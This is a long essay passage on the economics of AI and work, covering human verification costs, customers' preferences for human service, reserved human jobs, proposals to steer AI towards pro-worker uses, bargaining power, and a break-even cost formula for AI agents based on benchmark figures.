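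Gains from AI can also arrive late and all at once. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* models chains of steps in which improvements bring gains only after AI quality passes a threshold that makes it worthwhile to automate longer runs of steps.

### Checking what machines produce

Checking could be the lasting weak link. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of having an agent do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. Compute keeps lowering the cost of the work, while the cost of checking depends on human time and experience. They suggest this is why people first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, which take seconds to check.

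Suppose a lawyer takes five hours to draft a contract and one hour to check a draft. If an agent drafts contracts for free, she can finish five times as many as before. Even if the agent becomes a thousand times faster, she cannot finish more than that, and clients who need her approval will pay for her time.

Catalini and colleagues don't think this arrangement is stable. Junior staff learn to check work by doing it, so automating junior work reduces the number of future experts. Today's experts record their judgement in the data that trains their replacements. Firms are also tempted to skip the check when it costs more than they expect to lose from mistakes, especially if other people bear part of the loss. Using one AI system to check another is cheaper, but both may miss the same mistakes. They expect pay to shift towards people who can verify results or take legal responsibility for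 them, and to fall towards the price of compute in any work that is easy to measure, however much training it requires.

This theory comes with no estimate of how large the effect would be. It is most persuasive for work where mistakes show up late and someone must answer for them, such as structural engineering. It is much weaker where a program can check the work, as when software has to pass a full set of tests. It is also unclear whether checking would employ many people, since one expert can approve the work of many agents.

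### Slow adoption

Weak links can lie in firms as well as in technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists sceptical of AI forecasts, expect adoption to lag behind new capabilities. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, groups them with Acemoglu as "the patient". In Tawil's summary, this camp thinks AI will need more than ten years to do many work tasks reliably, because it breaks down in unusual cases, learns poorly on the job and requires firms to reorganise. Workers would therefore have time to move into supervising AI and related tasks.

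Earlier technologies spread slowly. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam in the American economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. Cost is one reason for slow adoption. *AI and Scale* (2026) studies computer vision, which a firm must pay to train for its own purposes. Large firms can spread that cost over more work, so they adopt first. The model projects that 23 per cent of American firms, with 60 per cent of employment, will have automated vision tasks by 2035. In the model, labour's share falls at first and later recovers, as AI changes from a substitute for labour into a complement.

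Digital workers may spread faster than power stations did, because they need less new equipment on the customer's premises. A speaker in Epoch AI's podcast episode *AI in 2040* says that AI has so far spread extraordinarily fast, without the obstacles people expected. The difficulty of changing a firm's routines also protects its workers only while the firm survives. A new company has no old routines to reorganise, and Imas points to warehouses abroad that their owners designed from the start to run almost without people.

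### If people are no longer the weak link

Weak links, the tasks that hold back output, help workers only if people do them. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, accepts that bottlenecks will always exist but expects them to be things like energy. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, negotiating a delicate deal, and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger predicts that by about 2030 AI and robots will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth depends on, and that growth will be at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. The elasticity of substitution between tasks would then hardly matter for wages, because it describes how scarce the remaining tasks are, not who does them.

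The forecast for robots is doubtful because it relies on AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks carrying over to physical ones. Jones observes that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop since they completed a desert race in 2005. The logic is sound, however, and Jones and Tonetti agree with it. They write that unless people must always do some essential tasks, the feedback between automation and research eventually dominates. Their argument therefore concerns how long human labour stays scarce, and it gives no reason to expect scarcity to last once agents and robots match people at everything.

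How long that takes is also what Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, disputes. He was responding to a version of the paper from January 2026, in which Jones and Tonetti projected that income would be only 4 per cent above trend by 2040. Coey had several objections:

- Inventors will aim at the bottlenecks. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task alike, but a scarce and expensive task is the one that firms most want to automate.
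- AI may improve AI. The model has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent a feedback loop within AI research.
- AI may change how research works, for example by helping scientists to search through earlier results, so past data may be a poor guide.
- Digital workers deserve a separate place in the model, as a kind of labour that grows with investment in AI.
- People often do bottleneck tasks with the help of machines, whereas in the model each task goes entirely to one or the other.

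Jones and Tonetti's next version, dated 18 days after Coey's post, includes the fast scenario, in which all machines improve at the pace of the computer industry. This partly addresses the complaint about past data. The model still has one stock of ideas and no separate digital workers. Adding them might matter less than it seems, because machines in the model can already replace people completely within a task. Digital workers would change the outcome mainly if they could do the last tasks that other machines cannot, and the model's full-automation case covers that possibility.

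The point about inventors does more to weaken the hope of lasting high pay, because the more people earn at a weak link, the more inventors can make by removing it. Coey's last point favours workers. If better tools also make people more productive at the weak link, output and pay can both grow faster than in the model. He concedes that proposing extensions is much easier than building them, and nobody has yet shown how much each would change the forecast.

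Some tasks on Jones and Tonetti's list may stay with people even if machines become able to do them. For example, a machine might one day be able to calm a frightened patient, but families might still not want to entrust a parent to it. Bayesian Investor accepts that something may keep people working in sport and dementia care, but doubts that economic growth depends on either.

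## The view that customers will go on paying for people

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, thinks that a preference for human service, such as families' reluctance to leave a parent with a machine, could keep a large part of the workforce employed. In an April 2026 essay, *What will be scarce?*, Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on a person providing them, such as teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and live performance. In Restrepo's model, pay for this kind of supplementary work can't rise above the cost of the compute that could replace it, but that limit doesn't apply if customers refuse the replacement.

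Imas's first example is Starbucks. The technology to run its cafés without staff has existed for years, and the company cut staff and automated much of the coffee-making. It then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. This is weak evidence about AI, because it comes from one company and because a future robot, unlike a coffee machine, might be able to chat with customers.

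A job can be relational even if most of its tasks are not. In a debate with Trammell hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas described a doctor who delivers the diagnosis and comforts the patient after AI has taken over her paperwork and phone calls. If patients will pay extra for her to do that part, her job survives. Imas claims that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of rich economies, though he thinks labour's share of national income may well shrink. He is more worried about poorer countries that depend on making commodities for rich ones.

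### What people buy as they get richer

In 1900 about 40 per cent of American workers were in farming, and today fewer than 2 per cent are. Americans eat more than they did then, but there is a limit to how much anyone can eat. As machines made food cheaper, people spent the money they saved on factory goods and later on services, and workers moved into those industries.

Cheaper food makes everything else relatively more expensive (the price effect) and leaves households with more money to spend (the income effect). The income effect on a good depends on its income elasticity, the percentage by which purchases rise when income rises by 1 per cent. Suppose a household spends 20 per cent of its income on food, with an elasticity of 0.5, and 20 per cent on restaurants and lessons, with an elasticity of 1.5. If its income doubles and prices stay the same, food's share drops to 14 per cent and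 the share of restaurants and lessons rises to 28 per cent.

Imas relies on a 2021 study by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute more than 75 per cent of such historical shifts between sectors to income effects. An income effect would favour the relational sector even if machines improved equally fast everywhere, whereas the argument about weak links holds only if some tasks resist automation.

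American spending in 2022 fits the pattern. The richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth in total, and the gap was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Research by Joachim Hubmer, which Imas also cites, finds that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to make. But none of these households could have hired a machine that taught or waited at table as well as a person, so we can't tell from the figures whether they preferred to pay for people or had no alternative.

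### T-shirts and art prints

Imas's experiments come closer to separating the two. Imas and Madarász (2024) proposed in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* that people value a thing more when others want it and can't have it. Chicago Booth's *How Human Psychology Explains Exclusive Brands and Exclusionary Policies* describes an auction with 274 participants for a T-shirt made for the study, with bids capped at 15 dollars. The researchers barred some people at random in one group, let only those who signalled that they wanted the shirt bid in a second, and let anyone bid in a third. Average bids were highest in the group with random exclusion. Imas says that people were willing to pay roughly twice as much when they learned that others would be excluded.

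In newer work by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for physical art prints described as involving more or less AI. Being the only copy, instead of one of many, added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print and 21 per cent to that of an AI-made one. Imas attributes the difference to people seeing anything AI has touched as reproducible, however few copies exist. He gave Patel a stronger version of the result, saying that the number of copies made no difference to the value of the AI prints.

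These results support a premium for human work, but they are only weak evidence about jobs. Exclusivity also raised the price of a T-shirt, which nobody valued for who made it, and by the essay's figures it raised the price of AI art. A company could therefore sell exclusivity by limiting the supply of a machine-made product. The experiments also concern objects, while most of the jobs Imas has in mind are services. *The economist who was terrified of AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Imas's view that artists and performers are "red herrings" and that baristas, who simply offer human company, are a better example.

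### Jobs that society reserves for people

Law or custom could also keep people in work, whatever individual customers prefer. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, which a society might keep for people even after machines could do them. They extend their model so that wages depend on the share of tasks that society allows machines to do, which can be lower, but not higher, than the share machines are able to do.

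By the threshold given earlier, labour stays scarce as long as the share of tasks reserved for people is larger than 1 ÷ (1 + capital per worker). Once investors have built all the capital that is worth building, the wage settles at

w = [(A^(1−σ) − R^(1−σ) × Ψ) ÷ (1 − Ψ)]^(1/(1−σ)),

where Ψ is the share of tasks that society lets machines do, A the level of technology, R the lowest return savers accept and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The values behind the simulations described earlier are 0.5 for A, 0.14 for R and 0.5 for σ, with a starting wage of about 1.4. They give:

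| Share of tasks reserved for people | Capital per worker needed to keep labour scarce | Long-run wage |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (the starting share) | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 4 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 19 | 49 |
| 1% | 99 | about 1,130 |
| None | impossible | 0.5 |

A tiny reserve of human tasks eventually pays far better than a large one, because machines do almost everything else in vast quantities and the whole workforce concentrates on the few tasks left. But reaching those higher wages takes many years of investment, and wages can collapse in the meantime. If the reserve is fixed and technology does not improve, wages also stop growing once they reach the level in the table. They grow fastest, at 18 per cent a year, if society gives up human tasks at the threshold rate mentioned earlier, 9 per cent a year. A reserve that began at 39 per cent of tasks would then shrink to about 6 per cent after 20 years.

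These wages depend on two generous assumptions. The first is that the tasks reserved for people are essential, so nobody can go without them when they become expensive. The second is that every worker can do them. If only a few people could work as judges or priests, reserving those jobs for humans would make only those few rich.

Korinek and Suh also doubt that such reserves would last. If AI judges were plainly fairer and more consistent than human judges, it would become hard to defend leaving cases to humans. Robot priests might also become so hard to tell from human ones that custom could no longer keep them out. Trammell told Patel that he considers all such barriers, including professional licences, transitional, because political systems run by more efficient AI would probably outcompete the others.

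### Trammell's reply

Trammell's essay for Forethought came out two weeks before Imas's, which answers it. It starts by making the case for human labour as strong as possible. Suppose people consume two things, machine-made goods K and human services L, and their satisfaction is

u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

The preference for people is mild. Machine-made goods alone can bring satisfaction to 10, and human services can add at most 1. Prices are proportional to marginal utility, the satisfaction from one more unit, which is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human services. Multiplying each by the quantity gives the spending on it, in units of satisfaction. With L fixed at 1, because the number of people doesn't grow:

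| Machine-made goods per person | Spending on machine-made goods | Spending on human services | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% |

People who already have ten units of machine-made goods barely want another, so the price of those goods collapses, while a concert is worth as much as before. Labour's share of income therefore rises towards 100 per cent, even though people could live very well without any human services. Trammell says standard growth models tend to miss this, partly because they treat everything people buy as a single "output".

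He nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero, mainly because inventors keep creating new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly everything on singers. The share spent on singers is still close to zero because people bought new goods such as cars and smartphones instead. Coca-Cola Original had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today, although it has kept its identity and its fans. Hubmer's data show the same tendency. Labour's share has fallen as technology created new uses for capital, even though richer Americans favour labour-intensive goods.

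To include new goods, Trammell replaces the fixed ceiling of 10 with a number N that rises as people invent things:

u = N × (1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

If N grows in step with K, and L is 1, labour's share is 1 ÷ (1 + K), which is 9 per cent when K is 10 and 1 per cent when K is 100. The same mild preference for people therefore leads to opposite forecasts, depending on whether inventors can keep finding new things for machines to make.

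Human services also take up the customer's time. Trammell notes that people spend more in total on films than on live theatre, and he expects most people to prefer a driverless taxi to a human driver even if the human were free. If machine-made and human entertainment compete for the same hours, people will stop choosing the human version, even when it is free, once the machine version gives more satisfaction per hour. Spending could also go to land, patented products, armies, lawsuits and longer lives. Mining makes up 1.2 per cent of American GDP, slightly more than the arts, entertainment and recreation industries together, and their wages come to less than 0.6 per cent.

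Imas replies that Trammell is asking about labour's share of income in the very long run, while he is asking which sectors will employ people as commodities become cheap. He adds that today's billionaires buy handmade clothes, handmade art and hand-prepared food. A comment under his essay, evidently by Trammell, objects that this predicts future spending about as well as a rich medieval Englishman's budget predicts that of an American earning 40,000 dollars a year. The objection is persuasive about performers but less so about nurses and teachers, who make up a large workforce today. Trammell's explanation for those jobs is that nobody has yet built a machine that can do the work.

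### Would customers still want a person?

Imas told Patel that his view fails if too few customers care whether a person is involved, and that economists lack the data to know how many do. He wants an experiment that would ask people what they would pay for a service with one human task and for the same service with none.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, ran a similar test with a product. Across three studies, 1,025 people, including 180 professionals such as game developers and graphic designers, redesigned simple computer games with the help of an AI coding agent. An AI also redesigned the games on its own, from a single prompt and without testing the result. Buyers then stated the most they would pay, in real money, to play a new game for at least a minute instead of the basic version. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games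 and 37 cents for the people's games.

Buyers couldn't tell the AI's games from the human ones. Those who weren't told who had designed a game put the chance that a human had at 59 per cent for the AI's games and 58 per cent for the human ones. Telling buyers who had designed a game hardly changed the AI's lead, which was 6.8 cents without the information and 6.0 cents with it. Telling them that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either. But the games lasted a minute, the buyers never met the designers, and the human designers had used AI too. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that familiarity between maker and customer might create a preference for human work that a label doesn't.

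Surveys give this view more support, but they may be misleading. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested a similar claim by showing 654 people a short story labelled as the work of either a person or an AI. Readers thought less of the story when it was labelled as an AI's, but they gave up as much money and working time to finish it as when it was labelled as a person's. Afterwards, almost 40 per cent said they would have paid less for a story written by an AI.

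The preference looks stronger where people want comfort. *Are you an AI?* (2026) covers 1,157 crisis-counselling conversations in which clients suspected that they were talking to an AI. Of these clients, 250 explicitly said they wanted a person and two said they wanted an AI. People who contact a counselling service are probably keener on human contact than most, and nobody asked the other clients which they preferred. Counsellors offered reassurance in 975 conversations, but only 534 of those clients became less suspicious. It is hard to charge more for human service if customers don't believe they are getting it. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners who heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones. Imas expects the new jobs to include "provenance certifiers", which a market for human service would need.

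Experience with AI may also change what people want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports studies with 1,951 people, some of whom talked in real time with either a person or a chatbot. The chatbot's support was better only for people who had chosen it, but the conversations shifted preferences even among people who had not chosen it. Imas suggested to Patel that evolution might preserve the taste for human company, because people who have it are more likely to find a mate, but that would take many generations, and AI is improving much faster.

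### Enough jobs, and enough pay?

Education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans, out of a workforce of roughly 160 million. Many of those jobs are only partly relational. Imas told Lichtenberg that the work of doctors and teachers is about half relational and half open to automation. If that were true of all 50 million jobs, the relational part would amount to 25 million full-time jobs. Employing the whole workforce in relational work would then take more than six times as much of it as Americans buy now.

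Customers would also need time to receive these services. If 160 million people each spent 35 hours a week on one-to-one services, the average American, including children, would receive more than 16 hours of service a week. That is possible for a rich society with a lot of free time. Services to groups take up much more of customers' time, because a teacher or musician with an audience of 20 uses 20 hours of other people's time for each hour worked. Mass employment would therefore have to consist mostly of one-to-one services, or of work such as cooking and tailoring that customers don't have to sit through.

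Jobs in human services may still pay poorly, because many people can learn to be a barista or a childminder. In Trammell's first formula, if a quarter of people work in human services and the other three quarters lose their jobs and join them, the price of an hour of service falls by 53 per cent, measured in machine-made goods. A modest rise in the supply of those goods, from 5 units per person to 5.75, would make up the loss. In the version where new inventions keep people wanting more, the price stays down however many goods the machines produce, though the goods improve. Imas acknowledges the risk, citing American telephone operators, whose jobs were automated between 1920 and 1940. They found other work, but at lower pay.

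Workers in the relational sector would also depend on who has money to spend. In Trammell's first example, with five units of machine-made goods per person, anyone with less than 38 per cent of the average budget buys no human services, while the very rich spend up to five sixths of their budgets on them. If most income went to the owners of machines, the number of people with work would depend on a small group of customers, some of whom prefer to invest. Patel points out that Mark Zuckerberg hires dancers and martial-arts instructors but keeps most of his fortune in Meta shares, and Meta uses its money to build data centres.

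## The view that replacing people is a choice

How much work is left for humans depends on customers and investors, but also on what engineers choose to build, how managers choose to use it, and what governments choose to tax. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that all three groups favour replacing people too much, and that they could favour it less without slowing technology down. The trap is named after Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed in 1950 to judge a machine's intelligence by whether people could tell its answers from a human's.

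Brynjolfsson distinguishes automation, in which a machine does what people already do, from augmentation, in which a machine lets them do something new. A builder with a bulldozer is worth far more to an employer than one with a shovel. Jet engines let each pilot carry many more passengers, but people flew so much more that airlines needed more pilots. Median pay per hour has grown more than tenfold since 1820, and Brynjolfsson attributes most of that growth to augmentation.

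He also thinks imitation creates less wealth. If engineers in Greece 3,500 years ago had built machines that could herd sheep, make pots, weave tunics and bleed the sick, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but nothing like modern living standards or health, because most of the value created since then comes from goods and services that no ancient king could buy.

His argument about power doesn't depend on this. A worker who knows something the firm can't do without can ask for good pay and a say in decisions, because the firm can't get that knowledge without her. Once a machine can do what she does, its owner can copy or sell that ability. She then depends on the owner's goodwill, or on a government that taxes the owner, and has little leverage if either stops paying her. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because people without power have no way to get it back. He offers free trade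 as a warning. Economists recommended it on the understanding that the winners would compensate the losers, but the winners gained power and went back on the bargain.

### Why imitation is tempting

Engineers who set out to copy a human skill know it can be done, because people already do it. Professors can give such projects to graduate students without inventing a new problem. Managers find it simpler to swap a machine into one task than to redesign the business, and they can easily measure whether the swap worked. Pay is the largest item in almost every company's budget, and many investors like firms that can grow without hiring.

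Taxes also encourage firms to replace workers. Brynjolfsson imagines two American firms that each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both may owe the same corporate tax, but the first firm and its staff also pay payroll and income taxes. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains.

Suppose taxes add 25 per cent to the cost of employing a person and 5 per cent to the cost of software. A person who costs 100 dollars a day before tax then costs 125.

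| Software's daily cost before tax | After 5% tax | Firm's choice now | Choice if both faced the same tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130 | $136.50 | Person | Person |
| $110 | $115.50 | Software | Person |
| $60 | $63 | Software | Software |
| $10 | $10.50 | Software | Software |

Equal taxes change the decision only in the second row, where the software costs more than the person and the firm buys it because of the tax. At these rates, this happens when software costs between 100 and 119 dollars. Taxing the two equally would therefore prevent some wasteful automation, but it would not change the decision when a digital worker costs a tenth of a salary.

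### Technology that creates new tasks

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, want governments to steer AI towards work that people will do. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do, and they illustrate this with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics.

One tool guides untrained people through aircraft repairs. Airlines might hire more mechanics as a result, but pay would fall because the skill would no longer be scarce. A second tool helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults, which makes them more useful but also lets beginners compete with veterans. A third teaches mechanics to service spacecraft. Almost nobody does that job yet, so the newcomers gain without hurting other workers.

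Apps such as Uber had effects like those of the first tool. Drivers no longer needed to know a city's streets, and the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by well over half between 2000 and 2018. Their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the average for all workers.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider five types of technology and count only those that create new tasks as pro-worker without qualification. They say new tasks have done the most to offset automation in the past. Labour's share of American income rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, even as machines spread. It has fallen since, most steeply in manufacturing, where it went from 74 per cent in 1981 to 46 per cent in 2016.

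### How much of today's work is new

The finding that most Americans work in occupations that did not exist in 1940 comes from *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024). The US Census Bureau classifies the jobs people write on their forms using an index of roughly 30,000 titles, and adds a title once enough people report it. By comparing editions of the index, Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had jobs with titles added after 1940. "Airplane designer" was added in 1950 and "Technician, wind turbine" in 2010. A new title does not always mean a new job, however. "Sommelier" was also added in 2010, though restaurants had employed sommeliers long before.

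The 60 per cent is a rough estimate, because public census data do not show how many people hold each job title. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, the method counts 5 per cent of its workers as doing new work. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) used confidential survey forms to count people directly. They found that 18.3 per cent of workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970, compared with about one in three under the older method. The direct count may be too low, because it treats doubtful matches as old work. But if the older method overstates new work by the same proportion over the longer period, the share of work that is new since 1940 would be closer to a third than to 60 per cent.

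The 2024 research also supports Brynjolfsson's distinction between automation and augmentation. Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents with descriptions of each occupation's tasks and output. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks, as automatic mail sorting does for mail handlers, and as augmentation if it resembled the output, as fingernail repair does for nail technicians. New job titles appeared where there was more augmentation, but automation did not create them. To check that inventions were the cause, they used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict later patents, and the result held.

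New work has not always helped the people whom machines displaced. Between 1940 and 1980 it included many middle-paid factory and clerical jobs, but since 1980 it has mostly appeared in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. Autor and colleagues find that new work pays about 1.8 per cent more than older work for similar people in the same occupation, industry and county. The premium is 4.7 per cent for job titles introduced since 2000, 1.6 per cent for those from 1980 to 2000, and slightly negative for those from the 1970s. They think the premium fades as more people learn the skill.

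### Proposals for steering AI

Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why firms may not buy tools that create new work, even if those tools are valuable. AI companies have built their businesses around selling automation, and many of their researchers regard AGI as the highest goal. Managers may also want to weaken a union or replace staff who are paid more than they could earn elsewhere. Suppose an employee earns 140 dollars a day and could earn 100 at another firm. A machine that does her work for 120 saves her employer 20, but the economy spends 120 to free a worker whose work elsewhere is worth only 100. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do aim automation at tasks done by workers with this kind of pay advantage.

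They make nine proposals. The United States would tax hiring and equipment equally, and use its spending on health care and education to buy tools that support staff. It would direct research grants towards collaboration between people and AI, offer prizes for good designs, and hire more AI experts into government. It would enforce competition law against dominant AI firms, give workers a say in how employers use AI, and protect people whose work trains AI systems. It would also loosen licensing rules, so that a nurse with better tools could do some of a doctor's work.

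In the blog post *WTF is pro worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans, co-author of *O-Ring Automation*, objects that nobody can say which technologies are pro-worker. He points out that the definition requires a tool to expand people's abilities and also to keep those abilities valuable, which usually means scarce. Schools fail this test, because teaching everyone to read reduced the advantage of the few who already could, yet nobody thinks that universal education harms workers. Gans also sees no clear link between most of the proposals and a specific market failure. According to *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a think-tank, technology's effects on jobs depend on millions of business decisions that no plan from Washington can direct.

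The objection about schools reveals a weakness in the definition. The complaint about market failure is fair for some proposals, such as hiring AI experts, but not for taxes, because changing them would directly correct the distortion. Brynjolfsson already concedes that it can be hard in practice to tell a tool that complements workers from one that replaces them, so he prefers broad incentives and training to rules about particular technologies.

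### Employers' power over pay

Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer, of the Economic Policy Institute, a think-tank in Washington, consider the whole debate about technology a distraction. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), they reject the assumption that competition forces employers to pay workers the value of what they add. Changing jobs is hard, because a worker may have to find new childcare, switch health insurance or commute further. Employers can therefore pay less than the competitive wage without losing all their workers.

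A baker might add 150 dollars a day to her bakery's income, while her best alternative is worth 100 after the costs of moving. Any wage between 100 and 150 leaves both her and the bakery better off than if she left. With the same ovens, she might get 140 if she has a strong union and 110 if she doesn't.

Bivens and Zipperer blame the slow growth of typical American wages since 1979 on weaker unions, a neglected minimum wage and long periods of high unemployment. They note that in the late 1990s the internet spread and productivity grew quickly, yet pay rose for most workers because unemployment was low. Across business cycles since the Second World War, faster productivity growth coincided with lower average unemployment. Since 2000, the employment rate of people with a high-school diploma but no college degree has dropped sharply in the United States but not in other rich countries with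 the same technology.

Bivens and Zipperer use the electronic "black box" in long-distance lorries as an example of technology that can serve either employers or workers. Firms first installed it to check that drivers rested, and now use it to avoid paying for time when the cargo isn't moving. Drivers could just as well use it to prove that they had spent a day waiting at a port and were owed money for it. Bivens and Zipperer suspect that the Teamsters, the drivers' union, would have blocked the device in the 1950s.

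This evidence is persuasive about machines that still need workers, but a digital worker would limit the wage the baker could bargain for. If one could do all her work for 60 dollars a day, the bakery would pay her no more than 60, however well she negotiated, unless a contract or a law prevented it from replacing her. The historical figures also come from periods when people who lost work in one industry could find it in another. Bivens and Zipperer accept that AI might prove different but see no sign of it yet. In a May discussion published by the Economic Policy Institute (2026), they put their level of alarm at "pretty low". According to the published notes, governments would have to redistribute ownership of AI if it did devalue labour.

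### If agents can do the new tasks

New tasks would not help people much if digital workers could do those too. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that machines could take over an ever larger set of tasks until labour's share reaches zero, and they say new work has counteracted this. But their earlier patent research could measure only new jobs for people, because no census records the new tasks that went straight to machines.

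Korinek and Suh object that new jobs recombine elementary tasks that people could already do, and they give prompt engineering as an example. The census titles partly support this. Autor and colleagues write that new work often applies new expertise to an existing activity, as solar electricians do, or turns a small trade into a large one, as happened with nail care. Entirely new human activities are less common. An agent that had mastered ordinary electrical work might need to learn little more to install solar panels.

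The wage premium for new work would probably shrink too. It now lasts for years because people learn new skills slowly, but firms could copy an agent as soon as it had learned them.

Acemoglu and colleagues reply that AGI is distant, and that it would be foolish to plan as if it were certain to arrive. They add that a machine working alone must be nearly flawless, whereas an adviser can be useful despite its mistakes, much as a stethoscope helps a doctor without making the diagnosis. The first point is a good reason to build better tools now, since they could raise pay for as long as agents can't match people. The second is weaker, because people make mistakes too, and an agent only has to cost less than a person after the firm accounts for the mistakes of both.

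### Whether anyone can afford to hold back

A firm that pays workers 100 dollars a day while its rivals run agents for 60 will lose customers to those rivals. An agreement between one employer and its union therefore protects jobs only while the employer survives, and a rule meant to last has to bind all the firms in a market.

Countries face a similar problem. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, output grows by about 2 per cent a year with slow automation and 18 per cent once machines do everything. If two countries with equal output followed these paths for 20 years, the slower one would then produce about an eighteenth as much as the other. Few governments would accept that, if only because a rival could spend the extra output on weapons. The Economic Policy Institute discussion mentions a "token tax", a charge on the units of text that AI systems process. It would slow the use of AI but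 raise costs for a country's exporters.

Brynjolfsson, and Acemoglu and colleagues, answer that steering technology is different from holding it back. They expect new capabilities to create more wealth than doing existing work more cheaply, and ending a tax advantage for wasteful machines makes a country richer. This answer works as long as people with good tools can outperform agents working alone. If agents become both better and cheaper than people with tools, protecting jobs means giving up some wealth.

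The loss would be easiest to bear in services that face little foreign competition. Health care and education make up about a quarter of American GDP, and governments fund 43 per cent of health spending and 92 per cent of school spending. A government could therefore keep human teachers and nurses, and give them AI tools, whatever other countries did, though taxpayers would have to cover the extra cost.

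## What a digital worker costs and how many can be run

How much wealth a country would give up by protecting jobs depends on how much cheaper agents are than the people they could replace. The cost of an agent includes checking its work and paying for its failed attempts.

### The break-even rule

When a firm gives a task to an agent, each good result costs

(compute × price of compute + checking time × checker's hourly cost) ÷ success rate + expected cost of missed errors.

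The agent is the cheaper choice if this is less than

hours an employee needs × hourly wage × overheads.

Firms mostly pay for compute by the token, a fragment of a word that a language model reads or writes. An attempt that uses 2 million tokens at 5 dollars per million costs 10 dollars. The firm also pays for checking, which includes the time spent supervising the agent and reading the result. If half of attempts succeed, the firm pays on average for two attempts and two checks for each usable result. Missed errors also raise the average cost of a result, as in the earlier invoicing example. Employees make mistakes too, so only the difference between the cost of the agent's errors and the cost of theirs counts.

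*AlphaEval* (2026) estimates the cost of human labor by multiplying American wages by 1.3 to cover health insurance, pensions and paid leave, so an employee paid 50 dollars an hour costs 65. To estimate how many hours the work takes, *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) times at least two junior workers on each long office task and averages the two fastest times. Leaving out the slower attempts somewhat understates the cost of human labor.

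How often an agent fails can affect the cost of its work more than the price of each attempt. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), five agents wrote tasks for use in developing other AI systems. Their sessions all lasted between 41 and 48 minutes, but one agent took 202 minutes to produce a usable task and another took 410, almost entirely because so much of the work failed. The cost per usable task ranged from $4.81 to $27.69, and one agent cost 2.3 times as much as another but produced work of nearly the same quality.

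The formula assumes that the agent tries again until it succeeds. Often it will fail at the same task every time, and an employee will have to do the task instead. The break-even point doesn't change, because an attempt is still worth making only if it costs less than the cost of the employee's time multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds.

*Work Agents* (2026) notes that firms also have to connect agents to their own systems, repair failures and maintain the software. It cites evidence that two agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human checking to reach the same reliability.

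### A task that takes a working day

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested AI models on 77 long computing tasks. On average, a model took 94 minutes and cost 48 dollars per task. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, cost about 397 dollars per attempt and 838 dollars per solved task, which implies that it solved about 47 per cent of the tasks.

Suppose each task would take an engineer eight hours at 120 dollars an hour, including overheads, or 960 dollars in all. If the checker earns the same and catches every error, a good result from GPT-6 Astra costs:

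| Success rate | No checking | 30 minutes per attempt | 1 hour | 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1,588 | $1,828 | $2,068 | $2,548 |
| 47% (as measured) | $838 | $964 | $1,091 | $1,344 |
| 70% | $567 | $653 | $739 | $910 |
| 90% | $441 | $508 | $574 | $708 |

At the measured success rate, half an hour of checking per attempt raises the agent's cost to that of the engineer. With an hour of checking, the agent has to succeed 54 per cent of the time to break even. At a 90 per cent success rate, it is cheaper than the engineer even with two hours of checking per attempt.

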